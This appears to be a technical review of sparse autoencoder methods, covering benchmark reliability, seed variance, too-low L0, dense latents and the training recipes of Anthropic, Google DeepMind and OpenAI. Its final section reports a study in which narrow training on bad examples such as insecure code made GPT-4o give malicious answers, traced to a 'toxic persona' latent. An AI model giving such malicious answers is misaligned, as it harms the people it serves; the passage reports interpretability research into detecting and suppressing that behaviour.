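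Comparing two designs requires knowing how much scores vary when the SAEs stay the same. David Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, examined this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He took a JumpReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents from DeepMind's Gemma Scope release and ran each test on it five times, changing only the test's random seed. From the spread of the scores, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The table gives some of his results.

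| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall separation of facts | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The TPP score in the last row would have to nearly double before a single comparison could count as evidence. With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR scores also fell as SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, SCR was negatively correlated with the SAE's real quality when the test removed many latents. Chanin concluded that researchers should stop using either measure to evaluate SAEs.

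This weakens part of the case against L1, since TPP and SCR are two of the five measures on which the L1 SAEs did worse. But the L1 SAEs also did worse on RAVEL and loss recovered, which were among the most reliable measures in the audit. RAVEL's overall score was among the most repeatable, and reconstruction measures such as loss recovered separated SAEs more cleanly than any others. The fifth measure is absorption, which Chanin did not audit because it detects one specific fault and doesn't measure general quality.

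The small gaps among newer designs are less reliable. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested groups, with three training seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL's overall score and two scores from the probing test with 113 datasets. On several of the other 27, a different version came out best with each seed, so a researcher who trained each version once would have reported a winner that depended mostly on chance.

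TopK and JumpReLU SAEs may differ more than those four versions do, so SAEBench may still be able to separate them despite the audit's results. In a second experiment, Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 50 or 100 active latents. The average rank correlation between different measures was a moderate 0.44 for these more varied SAEs, compared with 0.08 for the four similar versions. The benchmarks can detect large differences between SAEs, but a single run per setting, which most comparisons use, is not enough to rank designs whose scores are nearly equal.

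### The same design with a different seed

Random seeds also change which latents an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, with different random starting weights. They then paired up the latents of the two SAEs so that the average similarity between partners was as high as possible, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

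For SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, only 42% of latents were shared between seeds. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B language model, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight SAEs.

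Shared latents had better explanations on average, but many latents that appeared in only one SAE also scored well. One of these unshared latents was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. One training run can therefore miss concepts that another run with the same recipe learns.

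SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents, which makes it hard to tell how a change of design affects them. Suppose a team trains one TopK SAE and one JumpReLU SAE and finds that half of their latents don't match. Two TopK SAEs with different seeds might have differed just as much. To attribute the mismatch to the design, the team would need to train several seeds of each and show that SAEs of different designs overlap less than SAEs of the same design.

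The activation function and loss affect the overlap between seeds. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty, shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies had reported over 90% overlap for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Gated SAEs can compute the same functions as JumpReLU SAEs, so the higher overlap more likely comes from training with L1 than from the shape of the activation function. The comparison did not include JumpReLU SAEs trained with an L0 penalty.

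This is a point in favour of L1 that fidelity curves don't show. A method that gives a different list each time is a poor way to list the features in a model. But stable latents aren't necessarily correct, because an SAE can have the same flaw on every run. For example, the L1 ReLU SAEs in SAEBench had more absorption than any other design.

Other settings also changed the overlap, which fell with more latents and larger $k$ and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up a model's activations, and that no single training run finds the complete set of features. If they are right, it may be a mistake to ask which design finds the true features, though one design can still be more useful than another for a particular task.

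### When the correct SAE scores worse

A more basic problem with sparsity-fidelity curves is that an SAE with the right latents can have a worse curve than one with the wrong latents. Suppose two features at right angles are both active with strength 1 on 90% of tokens, and only the first is active on the other 10%. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per token. If each latent represents one feature, the SAE has to leave out a feature on 90% of tokens. Each omission gives a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.9.

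If the second latent's direction is instead halfway between the two features, it exactly reconstructs the tokens with both features, and the first latent reconstructs the remaining tokens. The average error is zero, but the SAE no longer has a latent for the second feature. If the SAE could use two latents per token, the correct latents would also have zero error, and there would be no reason to mix the features.

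*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when L0 is too low, an SAE can reach a lower error by mixing correlated features than by representing the true ones. The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs on artificial activations made from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed its own feature with positive components of features that tended to occur with it, or negative components of features that tended not to. This SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0.

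They also proved that below the true L0, the correct SAE isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent would move away from the correct latents even if it started with them. In another experiment, they began training with too low an L0 and then raised it to the right value, but the SAE never fully recovered. Starting with too high an L0 and lowering it worked. Ending training with too high an L0 also mixed features, although many latents stayed correct.

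SAEBench separated the newer designs most clearly at an L0 below 100. If the true number of active features in Gemma 2 2B is higher than that, some of the lead in this range could come from mixing features more effectively. Curves at low L0 would then be a poor basis for choosing between TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. But the true number is unknown, and the results from artificial data with a fixed list of features may not apply to a language model.

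A more powerful encoder can make the problem worse. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs on larger artificial datasets with overlapping, correlated and hierarchical features. Matching Pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time, each chosen to fit what the earlier ones left over. They used the interference between overlapping features to improve reconstruction without learning the features themselves. ReLU, TopK, Gated and JumpReLU encoders pick their latents in one step, so they are less able to do this.

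For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggested choosing L0 by the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which tends to rise when latents mix features. On their artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 they chose this way matched the one at which SAEs did best on sparse probing. They concluded that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

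That conflicts with Anthropic's hopes for the newer designs in June 2024. Its researchers thought the lower error of TopK and Gated SAEs would let them train at lower L0 than before, which they wanted partly because the latents looked better there. They judged the latents by the text that activated them, but a latent can pass that test even if its decoder direction contains pieces of other features. Changing the activation function would not solve the problem, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same mixing in JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs.

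## Latents that fire on many tokens: flaw or finding

An SAE should describe each token with a few latents from a large dictionary, so a dense latent, one that is active on, say, a fifth of all text, looks like a failure. In February 2024 Anthropic abandoned a design with a better sparsity-fidelity curve because it produced many dense latents. In July DeepMind published JumpReLU, which also produced them, and considered it an improvement. By 2025 the two labs had nearly swapped positions, with DeepMind's researchers training SAEs to have fewer dense latents while Anthropic's were finding meanings in them.

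### The tanh penalty

Anthropic wanted to remove shrinkage while keeping a smooth penalty that gradient descent can minimise. It replaced the L1 cost of each activation $f$ with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are positive settings. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at 1. For a very weak activation the penalty has slope $A$, so it works like an L1 penalty with $\lambda = A$. For a strong activation the slope is almost zero and the cost stays close to $A/B$, so training has no reason to make the activation smaller.

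The table shows both penalties applied to the earlier problem, in which a single latent must reproduce one number, with $\lambda = A = 1$ and $B = 2$.

| True value | Best activation under L1 | Best activation under tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Both penalties drop the weakest value, but the tanh penalty barely changes the strongest. It is about the same for every strong activation, which makes it close to an L0 penalty, and it needs no substitute gradient.

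At equal L0, SAEs trained with tanh recovered more of the language model's performance than L1 SAEs, often by a wide margin. But Anthropic found their latents much harder to interpret and traced the problem to a larger number of dense latents, the densest of which were active on over 10% of tokens. Varying $A$ and $B$ over a wide range and making small changes to the architecture didn't fix the problem, and Anthropic put the method aside.

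Anthropic had no solid explanation for the link between tanh and dense latents. One theory was that L1 keeps latents sparse by penalising their strong activations. Suppose a latent is active on 30% of tokens, with a strength of 4. With the settings in the table, it adds 1.2 to the average L1 penalty per token but only 0.15 to the average tanh penalty, so tanh discourages dense latents much less. But if that were the whole explanation, a large enough tanh penalty should have eliminated the dense latents, and it didn't.

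### The same latents in TopK and Gated SAEs

When Anthropic tested TopK and Gated SAEs in June 2024, it counted how many latents were active on more than 1% and more than 0.1% of tokens.

| Design | L0 | Latents above 1% | Latents above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Anthropic wrote that both newer designs, TopK and Gated SAEs, had more dense latents than the L1 design. The TopK SAE had more latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens than the L1 SAE did, even at about half the L0. For the Gated SAE, the result depends on the cut-off. It had fewer latents than the L1 SAE that fired on more than 1% of tokens, but almost 14 times as many that fired on more than 0.1%.

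Anthropic's blind ratings found no clear difference between the designs, but the team examined the densest latents separately because they have an unusually large effect on the reconstruction. In a TopK run with $k = 100$, it found dozens of latents active on more than 10% of tokens, most of which seemed uninterpretable. Some other runs with high $k$ had several latents active on 20–50% of tokens with no clear explanation, though results were better at low $k$.

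Tanh, TopK and gating have little in common except that they all reduce shrinkage. Anthropic concluded that reducing shrinkage often produces dense latents, and that these become a serious problem only at high L0, which the newer designs could avoid because they had lower error. On this view, tanh "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least for large, very sparse dictionaries. Anthropic's follow-up in August supported this reassessment, and the company used a tanh penalty again in its January 2025 recipe.

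Gao and colleagues suggested that high L0 may cause trouble because an SAE with $k$ active latents could learn the $k$ directions along which the activations vary most and use all of them on every token. This is roughly what principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data, does. Such a solution gives poor reconstructions when $k$ is small but becomes competitive as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions. To look for these solutions in GPT-2 small, they measured the average density of each SAE's 768 densest latents, a number chosen to match the model's 768 dimensions. Dense solutions began to appear at around $k = 256$ and were clear at $k = 512$, where adding more latents also reduced the error much less. These latents seemed noticeably less interpretable to the team.

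### Few latents, much of the activity

DeepMind used a stricter cut-off, counting latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. On the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more of these latents in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs, although the sparsest SAEs had almost none. With a cut-off of 1%, Gated SAEs had about as many dense latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more among the SAEs with the best fidelity. At both cut-offs, JumpReLU SAEs had no more dense latents than TopK SAEs.

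The JumpReLU paper describes latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens as less interpretable but rare, since they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,072, or fewer than 79 latents. But average L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so 78 latents that each fire on at least 10% of tokens would contribute at least 7.8 to it. In SAEs with an L0 below 100, that is a substantial share of the active latents a researcher sees when inspecting a passage.

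Random samples of latents would almost never include the densest ones. DeepMind's raters judged 135 latents from each design, so even if these made up 0.06% of a design's latents, its sample had only about an 8% chance of containing one. The finding that the designs were similarly interpretable is therefore almost no evidence about their densest latents. In a March 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind raised this objection to the usual practice of averaging scores over randomly chosen latents. They tried weighting each latent's score by its frequency instead, so that a latent active on 20% of tokens counts as much as 200 latents active on 0.1%.

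Dense latents also make it harder to compare the fidelity of SAE designs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested that Gated SAEs might already be close to the best sparsity-fidelity curve possible without latents that fire very frequently. If so, removing these latents from JumpReLU SAEs would move their curve back towards that of Gated SAEs, and JumpReLU's advantage would come from allowing dense latents rather than from learning better sparse ones.

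Training JumpReLU with an L1 penalty instead of L0 could test part of this. In an online discussion, *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a member of the team reported that this change gave a worse curve, definitely not much better than that of Gated SAEs. They guessed that it would also remove the frequent latents. The team had not checked this, so the suggestion about Gated SAEs is plausible but unconfirmed.

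### Penalties on frequency

An ordinary L0 penalty depends only on total activity, so it is the same for one latent active on 20% of tokens as for twenty latents active on 1% each. A penalty that grows faster than frequency would push training to spread the activity across more latents. For example, if each latent's penalty were the square of its frequency, the penalty would be 0.04 for the dense latent and 0.002 in total for the twenty sparser ones.

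JumpReLU's training method makes it easy to add a penalty on latents that fire often. A latent's firing frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch, so the straight-through estimator already provides a gradient for it.

In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one targeting high-frequency latents. A reader objected that dense latents might together describe a part of the activation space that the language model uses on most tokens. Splitting them up could then raise interpretability scores while making the SAE less faithful to the model. The reader also saw no principled reason to consider how activity is spread across latents as well as its total.

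The researchers agreed that this could be happening. They offered the penalty as a proof of concept and did not claim it was better than standard training. They said they would have checked it further if they had been continuing their work on SAEs. One of them defended using an ad hoc penalty, arguing that such methods have often succeeded in machine learning when the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader replied that automated interpretability scores do not reliably measure that.

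For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind kept the penalty that steers L0 towards a target and added another on latents that fire frequently. With an aggressive version of the added penalty, no latents were active on more than 10% of tokens. The team measured the frequencies on about 51 million tokens (50,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each), so it is very unlikely to have missed a latent that fired that often.

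It is less clear how much a frequency penalty reduces fidelity. The penalty cannot improve the best reconstruction possible at a given L0, because it only discourages some of the SAEs that training could otherwise produce. The main text of the Gemma Scope 2 paper does not report how much worse reconstruction was with the aggressive version. Without a comparison at equal L0, there is no way to tell whether the penalty lowered JumpReLU's fidelity to the level of Gated SAEs, as DeepMind thought possible in 2024.

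The benefit to interpretability may also be modest. In automated tests on Gemma 3 1B, a language model used each latent's explanation to predict which passages would activate it, and latents that fire more often scored only slightly worse.

### Evidence that dense latents reflect the model

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct argument against removing dense latents. Rajamanoharan co-authored both this paper and the frequency penalty, so the disagreement is not simply between labs.

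The team's main experiment tested whether the training procedure produces dense latents regardless of the data. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the part of every activation vector that the dense latents' directions could represent, and trained new SAEs on what was left. As a control, they did the same with the directions of an equal number of sparser latents. The new SAEs had far fewer dense latents after the dense latents' directions were removed, but not in the control. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

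This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but it doesn't show that the language model uses each of them as a separate feature. If an SAE used dense latents only because some directions vary a lot on every token, removing those directions would also make the dense latents disappear.

The geometry of the latents partly explains their density. Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Activations in these SAEs cannot be negative, so representing a quantity that can be positive or negative takes two latents, one for each sign. If the quantity is rarely close to zero, one of the two is active on almost every token. To measure this pairing, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and scored each latent by its highest product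 with any other. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, where 1 means an exact opposite. The pattern appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained with different random seeds learned dense latents that covered the same part of the activation space, though the individual latents differed. Two directions that span a plane still span it after being rotated together within it, and when both are active on nearly every token, sparsity does little to favor one rotation over another. A dense latent could therefore look meaningless on its own even if the plane it helps span is meaningful.

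Sun and colleagues then looked for meanings in DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They found six kinds of dense latent:

| Kind | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | The current topic, with a meaning that changes between texts |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next |
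| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful words | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most |

Some of these would be useful to a language model on nearly every token. For example, knowing how far a sentence has gone helps in predicting a full stop. The last kind is closest to the compression that worried OpenAI, but typically only one pair of latents matched the main direction of variation. Changing the SAE's size or L0 did not remove that pair or add many more. Simple compression therefore explains few of the dense latents in these SAEs, although OpenAI saw the problem mainly at a much higher $k$ relative to the number of dimensions.

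Some of the clearest causal evidence concerns the nullspace latents, which made up 40% of the dense latents at the last layer. Some of them affect how confident the model is. Before predicting a token, Gemma rescales its activation vector to a standard size. A large component in a direction that favours no particular token makes the rest of the vector smaller after rescaling, which leaves the model less certain. When the researchers removed the direction of one pair of these latents, the model became more confident. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed, as expected if the latents act through rescaling. Removing other nullspace latents had little effect.

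The evidence for context-binding latents is more tentative. One pair of latents tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, but healthcare and a press conference in another. The team pushed Gemma's activations towards one latent of a pair and asked another language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 best-performing pairs, that model was unsure in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. These latents may work like temporary labels, although the team could not rule out that each has one very abstract meaning. If they are labels, rating them on examples from unrelated texts would make them look uninterpretable even though they have a clear effect.

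Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents. They suspected that some of the rest were noisy mixtures of sparse features, which a frequency penalty might usefully separate. They studied the latents' meanings mainly in one family of JumpReLU SAEs on one language model.

In April 2025 Anthropic reported similar findings for a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, whose sparse latents reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers rather than the transcoder's own input. The team had often assumed that dense latents were noise. When it examined the ten densest in a transcoder with 30 million latents, it found plausible meanings for six, many of them related to punctuation or grammar. It had expected such a large dictionary to split dense latents into more specific ones. Because these ten remained dense, it suspected that all of them had some interpretable role. The transcoder's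 latents did not form opposite pairs, so the geometry found in SAEs may not carry over to other tools.

### What would decide between removing and keeping them

Artificial data could distinguish between the two explanations, because researchers know which features it contains. If SAEs learn dense latents even when every true feature is rare, training must be creating them. If the data contains dense features and a frequency penalty breaks them into pieces, the penalty is harmful. The test would have to compare the learned latents with the true features, because good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs explained 71% of the variance in artificial data but recovered only the most frequent of the true features.

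Artificial data cannot show which kind of feature a real language model has. Finding out requires training JumpReLU SAEs with and without the frequency penalty, at the same L0 and with several seeds, then examining the latents that replace each dense one. Suppose a latent for position in a sentence is replaced by one for position in legal text and another for position in code. If both have the same effect on the model's predictions, the penalty has split one feature arbitrarily. If they respond to different things and changing each one affects the predictions differently, the dense latent was probably a mixture of features, and removing it was an improvement.

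A test of whether dense latents are real would have to treat them as a group, because their individual directions change with the seed. It would also have to weight interpretability scores by how often each latent fires, so that a handful of dense latents could affect the result. If the group is real, neither standard training nor a frequency penalty handles it well. Sun and colleagues suggest designs that reserve part of the SAE for dense directions, which would keep the other latents sparse without forcing everything in the model to be sparse.

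## What each lab used from 2025 on

In January 2025 Anthropic published a recipe that replaced ReLU with DeepMind's JumpReLU, and L1 with the tanh penalty it had rejected a year earlier. ReLU and L1 were the two parts of its 2023 design that it had kept the longest. DeepMind kept JumpReLU for its next large release but changed the loss. OpenAI continued to use TopK with many of its 2024 settings.

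### Anthropic's January 2025 recipe

Anthropic offered the recipe as a starting point for other groups and said that it had not tested every choice separately. For an SAE, the loss on an input $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda_S\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\big) + \lambda_P\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

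where $\theta_i$ is the learned JumpReLU threshold of latent $i$ and $c = 4$. The recipe gives values of 10 to 20 for $\lambda_S$.

The second term is the sparsity penalty. Like the April 2024 penalty, it depends on $f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$, the size of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. Both recipes also scale their inputs the same way, so the penalties are directly comparable. The table uses the default weights, 5 for L1 and 20 for tanh.

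| Size of contribution | L1 penalty, April 2024 | Tanh penalty, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 20.0 |

Above a contribution of about 0.5, January's tanh penalty is nearly constant at 20 per active latent. When a single latent has to reproduce one number, the April penalty sets values below 2.5 to zero and lowers all others by 2.5. The January penalty sets values below about 4.5 to zero and barely shrinks the rest.

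The last term, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, applies to inactive latents. The printed formula uses the activation $f_i$, which is zero for every inactive latent, so the term lowers the latent's threshold. Judging by the name, Anthropic may have meant the pre-activation, and then the term would also raise the encoder's score. Either way, each token on which a latent is inactive moves it closer to firing, even if the latent never affects the reconstruction.

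The pre-act loss has a weight, $\lambda_P$, of only $3\times10^{-6}$. The weight has to be small because a latent that fires on one token in 100,000 incurs this loss on the other 99,999. At the starting thresholds, and with decoder directions of length 1, a million inactive latents would add a total of about 3.3 to the loss, less than the sparsity penalty for one strongly active latent. Anthropic found the pre-act loss extremely helpful in reducing dead latents but gave no figures.

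Anthropic also uses the sparsity penalty to train every parameter, whereas DeepMind's 2024 method uses it to train only the thresholds. When a latent is active, the tanh penalty can therefore change its encoder weights, its bias and the length of its decoder vector. The effect is strongest for weak contributions, because the tanh curve is almost flat for strong ones.

The starting point and the schedule are also new. For an SAE with $m$ latents, the recipe works as follows:

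1. Draw the decoder's entries at random between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives each direction a length of about 0.58.
2. Set the encoder to the decoder's transpose multiplied by $n/m$.
3. Run a sample of the data and choose each latent's bias so that the latent is active on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of tokens.
4. Raise $\lambda_S$ from zero to its final value over the whole of training. In April 2024 the increase took only the first 5%.
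5. Lower the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training, as in April.

The biases give the SAE an average L0 of about 10,000 at the start, whatever its size. With a million latents, each is active on about 1% of tokens, so every latent gets a gradient from the reconstruction error before the penalty becomes strong. Anthropic thought this was important for avoiding dead latents. Because the number of latents active at the start no longer grows with the SAE, the biases may also solve a problem from the April update, in which the starting error rose with the number of latents.

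After training, Anthropic still rescales the SAE so that every decoder direction has length 1. It used the same loss for crosscoders, which apply a sparse dictionary to several layers or models at once.

### Matryoshka SAEs

DeepMind's main addition in 2025 was a change to the reconstruction loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matryoshka SAEs, which are made of nested dictionaries and named after Russian nesting dolls. The design adapts an idea from earlier work on embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to represent texts and images. In that work, the first entries of each vector had to form a usable embedding on their own.

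They targeted three problems that get worse as SAEs grow. In absorption, a general latent stays off whenever a more specific latent can also represent its concept. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace the general one entirely. In feature composition, the SAE merges independent concepts into one latent, such as "red triangle", instead of having separate latents for red and triangle. Each of these lets the SAE use fewer active latents without increasing its error.

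A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the input several times, using only the first $m$ latents each time:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of sizes, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead latents. If the sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, the first 1,000 latents are used in all three reconstructions and the last 12,000 are used in only one. The first 1,000 therefore have to reconstruct the input as well as they can by themselves, which favours general latents.

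A small example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the name "Lily" activates two features at right angles, each with strength 1, one for female words and one for that name. An SAE could represent them in two ways:

| | Active latents on "Lily" | Error of the full SAE | Error of the general latent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "Lily" latent absorbs the general feature | 1 | 0 | 2 |

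The training loss of an ordinary SAE favors absorption because absorption uses one fewer active latent without increasing the reconstruction error. In a Matryoshka SAE whose first group contains the general latent but not the specific one, absorption also adds 1 to the error of the first reconstruction, so it lowers the total loss only if using one fewer active latent reduces the loss by more than 1. If both latents are in the same group, the nested loss does not discourage absorption.

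Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which features formed a tree and a child feature appeared only with its parent. The ordinary SAE had as many latents as features, but its parent latents switched off when a child was active. The Matryoshka SAE kept them on and recovered the true feature directions with little overlap.

They saw the same fault in ordinary SAEs trained on a small language model of children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that was active on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent did not respond to "Lily", because another latent responded to that name instead.

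On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 of 40 had much less absorption and more distinct decoder directions than standard SAEs, but slightly higher reconstruction error. In SAEBench, they similarly had middling fidelity but the best absorption scores. A lab that chose designs only by their sparsity-fidelity curves would have rejected them.

The nested loss works with any of the labs' activation functions. Bussmann and colleagues used ReLU for the artificial data and BatchTopK for Gemma 2 2B, and DeepMind later used JumpReLU. But the loss doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

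### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Neel Nanda was an author of both Gemma Scope 2 and the Matryoshka paper. The release covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at the same three sites as in the first Gemma Scope. Most of the SAEs have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, and the largest have about a million.

The training recipe works as follows:

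1. Multiply all activation vectors from a site by one constant so that their average squared length is 1.
2. Start with random decoder directions of length 1, an encoder equal to the decoder's transpose, biases of zero and thresholds of 0.001.
3. Reconstruct the input through JumpReLU, with the nested Matryoshka loss.
4. Penalise the squared distance between L0 and its target, and add a penalty on latents that fire often.
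5. Raise the weight of the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 50,000 steps. DeepMind's JumpReLU recipe of July 2024 had used 10,000.
6. Correct the gradients and reset every decoder direction to length 1 at each step, as Anthropic did in 2023.

Most of these steps come from the 2024 recipes of DeepMind and Anthropic, and the list contains no auxiliary loss or resampling for dead latents. For a few SAEs, DeepMind added a short final stage that also trains on how well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction. Its loss is

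$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}$$

where MSE is the reconstruction error and KL measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's predicted probabilities for the next token. The factor $\alpha$ continually rescales KL to the size of the reconstruction error, so $\beta$ alone sets their relative weight. With $\beta = 1$ they count equally.

The Matryoshka loss's contribution is less clear. According to Google DeepMind's web page for Gemma Scope, it helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolves flaws, but the technical paper lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open question. The paper does show that latents early in the order fire more often than later ones, although the order doesn't follow frequency exactly. One would expect this pattern if the early latents were more general, but frequent firing alone doesn't show that a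 latent represents a general concept.

The release also contains transcoders and crosscoders. DeepMind typically trained the multi-layer versions with BatchTopK, then converted their encoders to JumpReLU by giving each latent a fixed threshold that reproduced its firing rate.

### Comparing the two bandwidths

Anthropic and DeepMind both train each JumpReLU threshold on the tokens that fall within a window around it. Anthropic's window has a width of 2 and DeepMind's has a width of 0.001, mostly because the labs scale their inputs differently.

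DeepMind scales activation vectors to a typical length of 1, while Anthropic scales them to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. DeepMind averages the squared lengths and Anthropic averages the lengths, but this matters little unless the lengths vary a lot. On Anthropic's scale, DeepMind's bandwidth is therefore $0.001\sqrt{n}$. For a model with 4,096 dimensions this is 0.064, so Anthropic's bandwidth is about 31 times as large. The ratio would be about 63 with 1,024 dimensions and 16 with 16,384.

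The decoder lengths need converting too. Rescaling a latent's decoder direction to length 1 multiplies its pre-activations, and so its window, by the original length. Anthropic's directions start with a length of about 0.58, which reduces its starting window to about 1.15. That is 18 times DeepMind's with 4,096 dimensions, but the ratio changes as the lengths change during training.

Anthropic also starts with higher thresholds. It initializes the logarithm of the threshold to 0.1, so the threshold itself starts at about 1.1. Its window runs from about 0.1 to 2.1, while DeepMind's runs from 0.0005 to 0.0015 around a starting threshold of 0.001. Relative to the starting threshold, Anthropic's window is less than twice as wide as DeepMind's.

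The remaining difference could still affect training, since DeepMind found that too wide a window made reconstruction worse. That result may not apply to Anthropic's recipe, which has a different penalty and sends the gradient to more of the weights. Anthropic published its window width but no comparison with other widths.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o dictionary

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE to look for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Earlier work had found this effect, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

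They trained a TopK SAE with $k = 64$ and 2.1 million latents on the residual stream at the middle layer of the base model, the version before chat training. To keep latents alive, they used the AuxK loss with the typical settings from June 2024.

The SAE differed from OpenAI's largest GPT-4 SAE more in its training data than in its design. It had an eighth as many latents but trained on 136 billion tokens instead of 40 billion, or about 27 times as many tokens per latent. The training passages were 1,024 tokens long instead of 64. These changes addressed two limitations of the GPT-4 run without a new activation function.

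Wang and colleagues compared each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training. They took the 1,000 latents whose activation increased most and added each one's decoder direction to GPT-4o's activations, to see which made the answers malicious. They narrowed these to ten. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour.

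This is good evidence that a TopK SAE can contain latents with a large and specific effect on behaviour. It doesn't show that TopK was necessary, because a JumpReLU SAE might have learned the same direction.

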